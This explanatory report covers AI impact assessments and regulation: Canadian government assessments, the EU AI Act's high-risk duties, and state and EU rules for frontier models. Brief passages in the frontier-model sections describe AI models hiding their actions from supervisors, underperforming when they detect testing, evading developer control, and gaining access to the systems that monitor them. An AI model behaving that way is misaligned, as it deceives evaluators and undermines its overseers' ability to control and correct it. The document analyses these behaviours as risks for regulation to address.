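Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show how the form works on a real system. When new information about a claimant arrives, such as a record from a former employer, officers may have to recalculate the person's unemployment benefit. There have been about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a model on past claims to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It would close the cases with no predicted change and send officers the ones most likely to matter.

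The department's answers gave a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score was too low for a deduction, so the current score stayed at 30, which put the system at level I. The data section contributed 18 of the 30 points, including four for using personal information and four for combining several sources. The impact section contributed only nine. Five of those came from questions on which the department chose the mildest answer, "little to no impact", which scores one point. These questions covered rights; equality and privacy; health; economic interests; and the environment.

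The department used an older version of the form. On the current scale, 30 points would be 18% of the maximum, and the system would need 14 more to reach level II. Several answers that scored nothing could plausibly have gone the other way:

- Claimants are not particularly vulnerable. They are, however, people who have lost work.
- The stakes of the decisions are not very high.
- The algorithm is not difficult to interpret or explain. It is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and the department also answered that the system can't produce reasons for its recommendations.
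- The system makes no assessments that require judgement.

If each of these were worth four points, like the question on personal information, changing all four would put the system at level II and trigger a peer review. Higher ratings for the effects on people would also add points. The department described the worst case as a claimant who is owed more money but whose case the model marks as "no change". It reported that the model identifies unchanged claims correctly 90% of the time. If this means one in ten of the cases marked "no change" is wrong, closing 100,000 of them would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit, some too low and some too high.

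The safeguards are random manual checks and a promise that an officer will do the recalculation if the claimant enquires. The second safeguard relies on claimants enquiring, but an underpaid claimant may have no reason to, because the low rating of level I means no notice is required.

Parts of the form also suggest that nobody read it critically. The department answered that the system exchanges data with other IT systems, which counted four points against it, and later that the information stays in a closed system with no connection to any other, which counted one point in its favour. It gave the same two sentences about reducing the backlog in answer to six questions, including why the effects on rights and freedoms will be small. It consulted no one outside the federal government. Level I may still be the right rating, because corrections to old claims could be small and easy to reverse,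 but the written answers don't give an outsider enough information to decide.

### How assessments fare in practice

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) studied how filling in an impact assessment form affects the people who do it. The participants were 38 students in a university course on AI ethics. During one 80-minute class, teams of three or four played the machine learning scientist, product manager and users' representative at a company planning a lifelike video chatbot. Half the teams had a general-purpose chatbot, and half had one that would conduct first interviews with job applicants. Each team completed one of three forms: Microsoft's, one from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council, or the Canadian questionnaire in the version the employment insurance team used. The students answered questions about their views before and after the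 exercise.

Half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product. On a five-point scale, their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and the responsibility they assigned to machine learning experts rose from 4.24 to 4.50. Some raised issues that none of them had listed beforehand, such as job losses and the need for audit trails. More of them also proposed concrete remedies.

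These shifts are small, and the study had no comparison group to show whether an hour's discussion without a form would have produced them too. The researchers ran no significance tests and describe the numbers as suggestive. The students' new concerns depended on which form they had used, which is more informative. Five students who had used Microsoft's form, which drew attention to stereotyping, listed it among their main worries afterwards, and no one else did. Several who had used the US government's form mentioned children, and only that form had a question about them.

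The students also found that a form can be completed without achieving much. Some could not see how the Canadian scores followed from their answers. One noticed that the Canadian form gives credit for having a procedure without specifying what it must contain. The employment insurance team, for example, earned two points for a documented process to test data for bias. Teams with the general-purpose chatbot struggled with questions designed for systems with a single use, especially on the Canadian form.

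A second study, *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), compares a finished assessment with the experience of the people affected. It examines the Canadian immigration department's system for sorting visitor visa applications from abroad. The system sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some routine applicants eligible. Officers, who don't see the system's rules or analysis, still screen those applicants and make every refusal. In its questionnaire, which put the system at level II, the department rated the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". In a peer review, the National Research Council praised the model, a decision tree, for its transparency.

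The researchers then collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, used software to group them by topic, and closely read the groups specifically about visitor visas, around 5% of the total. Applicants were trying to work out rules that the department considers well documented. They compared bank balances, asked whether a US visa would help, and passed on advice about refusal letters. They also wrote a lot about waiting. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November and did not know whether to reapply immediately or wait until the next year. The researchers conclude that assessments like this one neglect time as a source of harm. They also found that the assessment covers bias testing by gender but contains little about nationality or wealth, which applicants believed were decisive.

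The study draws on only about 160 posts by Reddit users, who, as the authors acknowledge, are not a representative sample of applicants. The posts also can't show that the software lengthened anyone's wait, and faster handling of routine cases may even leave officers more time for the others. But the study does establish a gap in the assessment. The system is meant to change how quickly the department deals with different people, so the waiting times of those it doesn't fast-track are an obvious thing to examine. Only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer, which leaves little room to raise a harm that the form's designers didn't think of.

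### Who decides what counts as harm

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) had predicted this kind of gap. It distinguishes harms, which people experience, from impacts, which are the measurable proxies that an assessment uses for them. Being out of work for months because of a faulty ranking is a harm, and a difference in selection rates is an impact. Somebody has to choose which impacts represent which harms. If the organisation under assessment chooses, it will tend to pick impacts it understands and can already measure, and it can then score well while people continue to suffer harms that nobody is counting. Drawing on impact assessment in other fields, including environmental protection, the paper concludes that the choice has to involve affected communities and several kinds of experts, and that it also requires a body with the power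 to demand changes.

Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, shares much of this scepticism but still defends the practice. He distinguishes two aims. The first is to make companies consider harm early and reduce it. He expects this to go badly at first, because only the company has the necessary knowledge and it will use its discretion to protect its profits and avoid liability. The second is to create a record from which regulators can learn what companies test, what they overlook and what the next rule should require. This can succeed even if compliance is patchy. Selbst also argues that routinely documenting decisions may, over time, strengthen the position of engineers who already care about reducing harm, and so change what the industry regards as normal.

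The evidence on how assessors choose harms favours Metcalf and colleagues. The students' new worries followed the prompts on their forms, the visa assessment missed the delays that applicants wrote about, and the employment insurance team rated its own system's effects as minimal with hardly any explanation. But the first finding also suggests a remedy. If people look for the harms that a form mentions, it matters a great deal who writes the questions, and visa applicants could have told the Canadian government to ask about delay.

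Selbst's argument about records holds up well where the records are public. Because Canada publishes its assessments, Das and colleagues could compare the visa assessment with applicants' accounts, and anyone can find the contradiction in the employment insurance form. The argument is weaker for the GDPR, which doesn't require publication, and for California, where even the regulator may receive a report that leaves out the harms. So far there is little evidence for the change of culture he hopes for, beyond the answers of 38 students at the end of a class. Neither study compared similar systems with and without an assessment, so neither can show how much harm assessments prevent.

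## What developers of high-risk systems must build and document

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must do most of its compliance work before the first sale. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system, and Article 17 sets requirements for the developer. For example, a company might train a model on 400,000 past consumer loans and sell it to banks as a credit score. The model estimates the chance that an applicant will miss repayments within a year, and each bank refuses applicants whose estimated risk is above its chosen cut-off. If the company launches the model after the high-risk duties start in December 2027, it will need everything in this table.

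| Article | Subject | What the company ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | A record of the harms it considered, its measures against them, and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk |
| 10 | Data | A description of the loan data, their origin and their gaps, with the results of bias checks |
| 11 and Annex IV | Technical documentation | A file for the authorities on the model's design, testing and monitoring |
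| 12 | Logging | A function that records events automatically while the model runs |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Instructions for use |
| 14 | Human oversight | Displays and controls that let a loan officer understand and overrule the score |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Accuracy figures in the instructions, and protection against faults and attacks |
| 17 | Quality management | Written procedures and named responsibilities for all of this work |

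### The risk management cycle

Article 9 requires a process that continues for the system's whole life. For the credit score, it would run as follows:

1. The company identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. One is that the model turns down members of an ethnic minority who would have repaid.
2. It estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, including under foreseeable misuse. A bank might, for instance, use a score designed for small loans to decide on mortgages.
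3. It chooses measures in a set order, which the European Commission's *Article 9* reproduces. The company must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It then controls the risks it can't eliminate, and gives banks information and, where appropriate, training.
4. It tests the model against metrics and thresholds that it fixed beforehand.
5. It judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, for each hazard and overall.
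6. It collects data from the banks after the sale, and goes back to the start if these reveal a new risk.

Removing postcodes from the model would be a design measure, sending borderline cases to a loan officer would be a control, and warning that the score is unreliable for recent immigrants would be information. Because the measures rank in that order, the company can't rely on the warning if it could have fixed the model.

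The cycle covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it excludes a bank's decision to stop lending in a poor district. The sixth step also depends on the banks, because they hold the repayment records. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The European Union's 2026 amendment replaced a binding template with this guidance to give developers more flexibility.

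### Who decides which risks are acceptable

Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who judges it or how. In practice the developer decides. The draft standard on the subject, *AI Risk Management* (2026), comes from CEN and CENELEC, two of the bodies that write the EU's technical standards. It requires developers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

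Suppose the company tests its model on 10,000 past loans that borrowers repaid, 1,000 of them to members of an ethnic minority. The model would have refused 10% of the majority borrowers and 20% of the minority borrowers. After the company removes some features that stood in for ethnicity, the refusal rate for minority borrowers falls to 13%. If 5,000 minority applicants a year would repay, the model will still refuse 650 of them.

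Whether that is acceptable depends on the comparison:

- If the model treated both groups equally, it would wrongly refuse 150 fewer minority applicants a year.
- If the banks' loan officers used to refuse 18% of such applicants, the model spares 250 people a year a wrong refusal.
- If a different design could reach 11%, at the price of more unpaid loans, the company could have spared another 100.

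Read literally, "as far as technically feasible" favours the third comparison, because it makes no allowance for cost. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, a critique of the Commission's original proposal, called the proposal's approach to acceptable risk unworkable. It recommended amendments to add reasonableness and a weighing of costs and benefits, along with more stakeholder involvement and guidance from regulators. The adopted paragraph on residual risk mentions neither reasonableness nor costs.

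There is a decent case for leaving the level open, since a single number could hardly suit both credit scores and medical devices, and the developer knows its system best. But the developer also profits from the sale, the applicants who bear the risk have no say, and developers of credit-scoring systems certify their own conformity. If two companies sold equally biased models, the one with looser criteria could pass while the one with stricter criteria failed.

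Thresholds fixed in advance limit this a little. A company that wrote down a maximum of 12% would have to explain why it sold a model at 13%. Discrimination law also applies whatever risk the developer has accepted.

### Data and bias checks

Article 10 requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, complete and free of errors. Loan data have a gap because nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid. If loan officers used to reject most minority applicants, the model has few examples of minority borrowers to learn from, and those few were probably unusually safe.

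Retraining can make the gap worse. The next set of repayment data leaves out everyone the model refused, so it can't show which refusals were mistakes. Article 10 requires developers to look for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, and Article 15 requires them to reduce this feedback in systems that keep learning. A bank can collect the missing outcomes by lending to a small random sample of applicants whom the model would narrowly refuse, though it will lose some money on these loans.

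To compare refusal rates by ethnicity, the company needs data that the GDPR specially protects. (Sex and age are ordinary personal data.) The new Article 4a, which took over and widened a paragraph of Article 10, lets developers of high-risk systems use specially protected data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
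- The developer limits reuse of the data and protects them with measures such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The developer records why it needed these data and why others would not do.

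Article 4a already applies, so companies can start testing before the other duties begin. Its conditions protect borrowers but make the checks harder to verify. An outside auditor would seem to count as another party, who can't access the data, in which case the company has to run the test itself. Once it deletes the data, nobody can repeat the test on the same borrowers. A bank that never recorded ethnicity would still have to ask its customers, or guess from names and addresses and accept some errors.

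### The technical file and the finished product

The company must compile a technical file for the authorities. Under Annex IV, the file must describe the model and its main design choices, the data, the oversight measures, the risk management system and the plan for monitoring after sale, and it must include signed and dated test reports. The company must finish the file before the sale, keep it up to date and store it for ten years. These articles don't give the banks or the public a right to see it.

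Small and medium-sized companies, and since the 2026 amendment also somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form that the Commission has to draw up. This saves money for companies that have little of it, but a company's size is a poor guide to how many people its system affects, since a company of twenty can build a score that banks apply to millions of applicants.

If the company uses a part supplied by another firm, such as a language model that reads applicants' bank statements, Article 25 requires a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

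Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, so a credit-scoring company must decide for itself what to record. A useful entry would include the time, the model version, the applicant's data, the score and the loan officer's decision. If the company updated the model in April, an investigator could not reconstruct a refusal from March without the version and the data. Developers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, while banks follow the record-keeping rules of financial law.

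**Instructions.** Article 13 requires developers to give deployers instructions that explain how to interpret the output, what input data the system needs, how to maintain it and how to collect its logs. The instructions must also include the performance figures that deployers need for their impact assessments. A bank using a credit-scoring system, for example, might learn that a score of 620 means a 4% chance of missed repayments and that the developer had little data on self-employed people.

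**Human oversight.** Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. For the credit score, this could mean a screen that lists the main factors behind each result, a warning when an applicant is unlike anyone in the training data, and a button to override the score. The company can build these features, but the bank decides whether the loan officer has enough time to use them.

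Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number. A high score can mislead, so the choice of metric matters. If 5% of borrowers miss repayments, a model that predicts that everyone will repay is 95% accurate but useless. The company must declare its metrics in the instructions, so a competent bank could spot this problem. The system must also withstand faults, such as a blank income field that the software reads as zero, and attacks, such as someone adding false records to the training data. A system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting those of Article 15.

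**Quality management.** Article 17 requires companies to have written procedures for design, testing, data management, changes to the system, incident reports and contact with authorities, and to state which managers and staff are responsible for what. A bank that builds its own score can meet much of this through the internal governance rules it already follows under financial law. The 2026 amendment lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified version of quality management that was previously reserved for the very smallest.

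### What Colorado requires instead

A developer in Colorado has much less to document. From 1 January 2027, its documentation must cover intended uses, data categories, known limitations, and instructions for appropriate use and human review, according to the Colorado General Assembly. The developer must tell deployers about material updates, and both must keep records of compliance for at least three years.

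This is roughly a short form of the EU's instructions for use. The summary of the act lists no accuracy figures, bias checks or risk management process, and no file for the authorities beyond the compliance records. The word "known" also gives companies a reason not to test for bias, since a company that never measures refusal rates by ethnicity may have no limitation to disclose, even if a gap exists. Article 10 requires EU developers to check for bias.

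One advantage of Colorado's version is that the deployer receives whatever documentation exists. In the EU, most of the detail goes into a file that the bank may never see. A short document that a lender reads could do more good than a long one that an authority never requests, but only if the developer has found something worth reporting.

### Voluntary frameworks

Many companies already follow voluntary frameworks for this work. The best known in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Like the European draft, it lets the organisation decide how much risk is tolerable.

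NIST's framework can still have legal effects. Colorado's 2024 law, since repealed, used it and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for companies' risk management. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a defence to companies that find a violation through their own review and substantially follow NIST's framework or a similar one.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and outside bodies can certify that the organisation meets them. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) is guidance on assessing a system's impact on people and society. The credit-scoring company could use it for the first steps of its risk cycle, and a bank could use it for a FRIA.

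Meeting either standard is not enough to comply with the AI Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system, so a company can hold one and still sell a poor model. The standard also covers risks to the organisation itself, such as reputational damage, whereas CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management expressly excludes these and covers only risks to people's health, safety and rights.

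### The European standards

The EU relies on technical standards to turn words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" into criteria a developer can check. Following them is voluntary, but developers have an incentive to do so because a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, according to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption begins only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that doesn't follow the standards can't rely on this presumption and has to convince the authorities that its system complies.

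So far one such standard, EN 18286, is in place. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's quality portal, gives the status of the others as of July.

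| Subject | Article | State in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | Published as EN 18286 |
| Risk management | 9 | Draft, open for comment since May |
| Datasets; bias | 10 | In development, as two standards |
| Logging; transparency; human oversight | 12, 13 and 14 | In development, as three standards |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |

The European drafts on accuracy in that list concern computer vision, so they don't help a credit-scoring company. An international standard on measuring the performance of classification models would suit the company better, but it is also still in development.

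The new standard EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work but can't settle whether a particular score is good enough, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in saying that it "changes everything". Similarly, an assessor could use the draft standard on risk management to check that a company set its criteria and carried out its tests, but not to judge whether a 13% refusal rate is too high. With standards like these, complying with Article 9 will mostly mean following a process, although the AI Act looked closer to a duty of result than older assessment laws did.

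Under time pressure, the standards bodies adopted a faster procedure in October 2025, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. If national members approve a draft at the comment stage, the bodies skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. A small group also took over the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that these steps could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

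EN 18286 went out for comment in late 2025 and reached the Official Journal about a year later. At that pace, the risk management standard would reach it around May 2027, leaving developers about six months to apply the standard before the duties start. A standard that goes out for comment in early 2027 would reach the Journal around early 2028, after the duties have started.

Outsiders also find it hard to follow the standards work. Standards bodies sell the finished texts, so a consumer group has to pay to read the standards that support a presumption of conformity. In late November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make the process more open. Openness matters more here than in standards for plugs or toys because the drafts deal with bias and fundamental rights, and the people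 affected have as much claim to be heard on those subjects as the engineers do.

### How record-keeping changes the people who keep the records

All of these duties depend on employees keeping accurate records. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) examines how keeping such records affects organisations internally. The idea of capture comes from Philip Agre, who argued in 1993 that computers can track work only after someone has reorganised it into steps that a computer can record. The researchers suspected that keeping records for accountability also leads organisations to reorganise work so that it can be recorded.

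The researchers recruited 400 people with experience in software development through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and kept 100 who reported working with or managing algorithmic systems. The respondents came from 21 countries and many industries, and most had five years' experience or less.

Record-keeping was already common. In 87% of the organisations software recorded information about the system automatically, and 47% also kept manual records. The reasons were mostly internal:

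| Purpose of the records | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Monitoring or improving the system's performance | 74% |
| Checking that it works correctly and finding faults | 65% |
| Monitoring or improving staff performance | 47% |
| Complying with laws and regulations | 31% |

Most respondents (58%) said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 called the changes positive. Some described colleagues who became more careful and took documentation more seriously. But 23% said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One reported "mass changes" to information to meet performance targets, which staff reversed after the audit. Another wrote of an "Orwellian feeling", and others mentioned colleagues who became depressed or less active in their work.

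The percentages are rough because the survey had only 100 respondents, recruited from a paid panel. It covered all kinds of algorithmic systems, few of which were probably under legal duties like those in the AI Act, and it relied on what people said about their own workplaces. It can't establish how often staff falsify records or whether records improve decisions, but it does show that the same records often serve managers as well as regulators. Almost half of the organisations used the records to watch staff, while only 11% of respondents said that anyone outside the organisation had ever queried or challenged them.

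For the credit score, logging conflicts with human oversight. A log of how often loan officers overrule the model is the best evidence that they exercise judgement, but it also shows a manager which officer disagrees most often. If the manager treats disagreement as a fault, officers will stop overruling the model, and an inspector may later take the lack of overrides as a sign that the model is accurate. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations limit how they use such records to monitor workers. A bank could, for example, keep overrides out of staff appraisals and have someone other than the officer's manager review them.

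## What developers of the largest models must assess and publish

The developer of a general-purpose model tests the model itself for dangerous capabilities, meaning what someone could do with it if they tried hard, and for dangerous failures, such as hiding its actions from the people supervising it. Because the model has no single use, the developer can't count the people it harms as a credit-scoring company can count the good borrowers it turns down. Some of the harms, such as an attack with an engineered virus, also have no past cases to count.

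Large developers began publishing such assessments voluntarily, but unevenly. In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Critics called this a breach of promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024 (Fortune, 2025), but no law required the report. New York's legislators later gave this kind of unevenness as a reason for the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in which they noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks but that "not all developers are providing information that is consistent and sufficient".

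### Documentation for every general-purpose model

The EU's lightest duties apply to all providers of general-purpose models, not just the largest. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a provider must

- keep technical documentation on the model's design, training and testing, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
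- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

Providers can use the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but following it is not conclusive proof. Its transparency chapter includes a standard documentation form. Providers that follow the copyright chapter agree to copy only works they can lawfully access, respect owners' opt-outs and name a contact for complaints, according to BCLP's summary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

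A firm that builds a résumé tool on someone else's model needs the second item to understand its own product. But a provider could complete all four without considering whether its model is too dangerous to release. Only the developers of the most capable models must consider this, under the Code's third chapter (on safety and security) and the three state laws.

### Which risks count

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

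- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes New York's law as having a threshold of 100 people and a test based on computing costs. The amended act, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), contains neither.

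The wording leaves gaps. A hacker who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid is supervising it, so the attack seems to fall outside the definition. Expert help from the model with a nerve agent would count, even if the same hacker asked for it. The single-incident rule could also exclude widespread fraud. If a model defrauded 300,000 people of $5,000 each, the losses would total $1.5 billion, but a court might treat them as 300,000 separate incidents.

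The Code covers more, requiring its signatories to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence includes making sophisticated attacks easier for human hackers, and harmful manipulation includes using persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs of large populations. Signatories must also look for other risks, drawing on a list that includes public mental health and the concentration of power.

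### Writing the framework

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework on ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year.

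New York lists the same ten topics as California, but its frameworks must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one, while Californian frameworks describe how the developer "approaches" it. A company that writes only that it consults outside experts "where appropriate" would probably have to add, in New York, when it consults them and about what, although the act doesn't define how much detail is enough. Illinois uses the Californian wording, and its framework duty starts in 2028, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026).

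The European Commission's Code prescribes much more of the content. For each risk, the developer normally defines tiers of capability and describes the safeguards it would need at each one. It also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, which gives officials some warning. The Code suggests that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development.

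METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of this chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show the AI Office in another way that it manages systemic risk.

### Thresholds and tests

A threshold states in advance what a model would have to be able to do before the developer takes stronger precautions. The state laws leave both the thresholds and the tests to the developer. The Code requires tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The developer must also use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art, and it can choose among several kinds:

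- Question sets test what a model knows, for example about growing a pathogen.
- Task-based tests give it a job to complete, such as breaking into a practice network.
- Red-teaming has people try to get harmful output past the safeguards.
- Human uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who don't.

A model may do poorly on a test only because the testers did a bad job. A model that fails a hacking task might succeed with better instructions, more attempts or a tool for reading code. It may also perform below its ability when it detects that it is being tested. The Code therefore requires developers to work systematically to bring out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation, and to include a safety margin for what the testers may still have missed.

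Suppose a model reaches a developer's tier if it solves 20 of 40 hacking tasks, and a new model solves 17. If earlier models gained up to five tasks after release because users found better tools, this one could reach 22. A margin of five tasks would lower the threshold to 15, so the developer should already treat the tier as reached.

Some risks can arise before release, such as a model causing harm while its developer is still working on it. The Code therefore asks for lighter tests throughout development, at trigger points the developer picks, such as each time training computation doubles. The full assessment comes before the model goes on the market.

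### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Under the Code, a developer may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The state laws contain no such rule. In California, a developer must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when it decides on a release, but the section doesn't forbid a release if the review finds high risks or inadequate safeguards. A developer could report a serious risk honestly and still release the model if its framework allowed it.

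The Code's rule is weaker than it looks because the developer also writes the criteria for what is acceptable. The developer must justify them to the AI Office, but the Code sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe, just as Article 9 sets no limit on wrongly refused loans.

The developer may also express its estimates in words, as Anthropic does in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk in the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. In the card for the next versions, it put the risk of catastrophic harm at "low rather than very low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Readers can't tell from these labels whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

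### Reporting at release

Developers must publish California's transparency report no later than the day they deploy the model. For smaller developers, the report mainly covers the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outsiders took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card that contains all this is enough. New York requires the same report, and Illinois also calls for the large developers' summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can more easily verify claims about the models.

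The Code requires a much longer document called a Model Report. In it, the developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The developer must also provide all the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and an outline of its plans for developing the model over the next six months. The samples let an official see whether a test measures what the developer claims.

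However, the Model Report goes to the AI Office, and the developer must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary can leave out sensitive commercial information. The developer doesn't need to publish one for a model that is about as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". The reference model can be one that has been through the full process, or one that was on the market before the Code came out, provided the developer has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The AI Office therefore learns more than the public does in California, but the EU's public is entitled to less information than Californians are. Europeans can still read the Californian reports, since the same companies usually publish them online.

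### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Staff may let the model write code for the next one, which could spread a fault to that model, or give it access to the systems meant to monitor it. The duty to publish a report doesn't apply to this internal use, because the state laws define "deploying" a model as making it available to someone else.

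The states rely on confidential reporting instead. Every three months, large developers send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to the change. The phrase "any assessment" is a weakness because it doesn't set how often developers must assess the risk. A company that assessed it once a year would have nothing new to send in most quarters.

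Anthropic publishes more than this. Its August 2026 risk report covers an unreleased model, "Model 2". The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suggests several possible reasons for keeping it internal, including that it may be too specialised, too dangerous or too helpful to competitors. The report's cut-off date was a month before publication, which he thinks now seems a long time ago, and a quarterly summary can be even more out of date.

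The Code applies to development and internal use as well as sales, but it doesn't require a separate report on internal models. The AI Office learns about them mainly when the developer is about to sell a product.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction; autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes; loss of control | Same | Same | Weapons of mass destruction; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; others the developer identifies |
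| Framework | Approach to ten topics | Same topics "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 | Measurable tiers, safeguards for each tier, forecasts |
| Release report | Summaries of assessments and results | Same | Same, machine-readable | Full results, samples and reasons for accepting the risk |
| Who sees these documents | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The AI Office in full; the public gets summaries if necessary |
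| Internal use | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Summary to an office in the Department of Financial Services, same interval | Summary to the state emergency agency, same interval | Assessment throughout development, without a separate report |

### How OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework sets thresholds for several kinds of capability, including cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High" in cybersecurity. It then announced, based on test results and expert assessments, that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical".

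OpenAI set out two conditions for that level before it released GPT-6 Astra, and a model that meets either one is Critical:

- It can find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

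In September 2026 OpenAI (2026) released Astra with a system card that describes it as the company's first model to reach Critical. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains the rating by saying that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, which matches the first condition. OpenAI added restrictions, including stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved copies and monitoring of its tool use.

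OpenAI also reports in the card that Astra handles everyday misuse, such as requests for help with fraud or violent attacks, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It found this both with difficult requests from real use and when human testers tried to provoke bad answers. Astra also refused fewer harmless requests, so the improvement didn't come simply from refusing more.

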